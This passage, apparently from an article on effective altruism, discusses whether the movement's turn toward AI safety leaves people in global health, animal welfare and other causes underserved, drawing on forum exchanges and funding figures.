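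Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had given nearly the opposite advice in 2022, when she suggested that people recruiting for existential risk work should talk less about EA. In her reply to MacAskill, she agreed that others had since taken that advice too far.

Nick Laing, another reader, thought MacAskill was judging EA too much by its supply of new ideas. GiveWell had recently raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and charities that began in EA were growing. Laing also warned against hurrying people with established careers into the next cause, because they would lose expertise and contacts that had taken years to build. MacAskill welcomed the successes but answered that EA is supposed to do the most good it can, and that the best priorities would probably change as AI did.

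### People who work on other causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that 25 per cent more people engaged with its programmes in 2025, but this total covers every cause and could rise even if one cause lost people. If a conference grew by 25 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,250 people, while its global health attendees fell from 150 to 100, those attendees would be right to feel that they were disappearing. CEA could test this by comparing how many attendees from each cause return the following year, and by asking those who don't return why.

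Without such figures, the best account of the problem comes from a 2026 EA Forum discussion. One participant, who did not work on AI, thought a movement could not be stable if it valued its methods above its conclusions but treated AI safety as the settled answer. One example was Forethought, which had once funded dozens of doctoral students in various subjects, who spent a month together in Oxford studying how to do the most good. It had since turned to research on superintelligent AI, mostly by its own staff.

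The participant also claimed that funding for other causes had dried up. Someone else disagreed, pointing to growth at GiveWell, Founders Pledge and the Animal Welfare Fund. Probably Good's job board had listed 148 jobs in four days, and only ten were explicitly in AI safety. The participant conceded that total funding had grown, but still saw fewer grants and fellowships for individuals than five years earlier. Both could be right, since a charity that distributes malaria nets can receive millions more without funding any fellowships.

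Reardon, who was by then trying to build EA communities at universities, replied that people can disagree and still cooperate. He accepted that CEA and 80,000 Hours had largely lost interest in worldviews that leave out transformative AI. But they still invited people from other causes to conferences and supported groups that discussed those causes, and he wanted to make use of that support.

The participant answered that many people in other causes already agreed that AI was the most important issue but did not want to start again in a new field. They had doctorates, jobs and colleagues in their own fields, sometimes because they had followed EA's advice ten years before. Someone in global health who can attend two conferences a year will probably learn more at two global health conferences than at an EA Global where most people work on AI.

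This is a stronger complaint than the one about funding, because it can be true even if nobody behaves badly. Reardon replied that specialists had probably never gained more from EA events than from events in their own field. He thought EA helped people choose a field and, later, stay motivated and aware of the world's other needs. That would still give an animal advocate a reason to speak to a student group, but a weaker reason to fly to a conference.

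Another participant said that about half the people who might come to a course think AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half think it is clearly overhyped, so a detailed session on either side's concerns is likely to lose the other half. Reardon thought EA should be where people form such opinions, by hearing the arguments for each. The first participant suggested that EA groups could become less like a professional association and more like a debating club or a liberal congregation, whose members do different work during the week. Reardon liked both ideas and had already considered holding events with a reading followed by a sermon or a debate.
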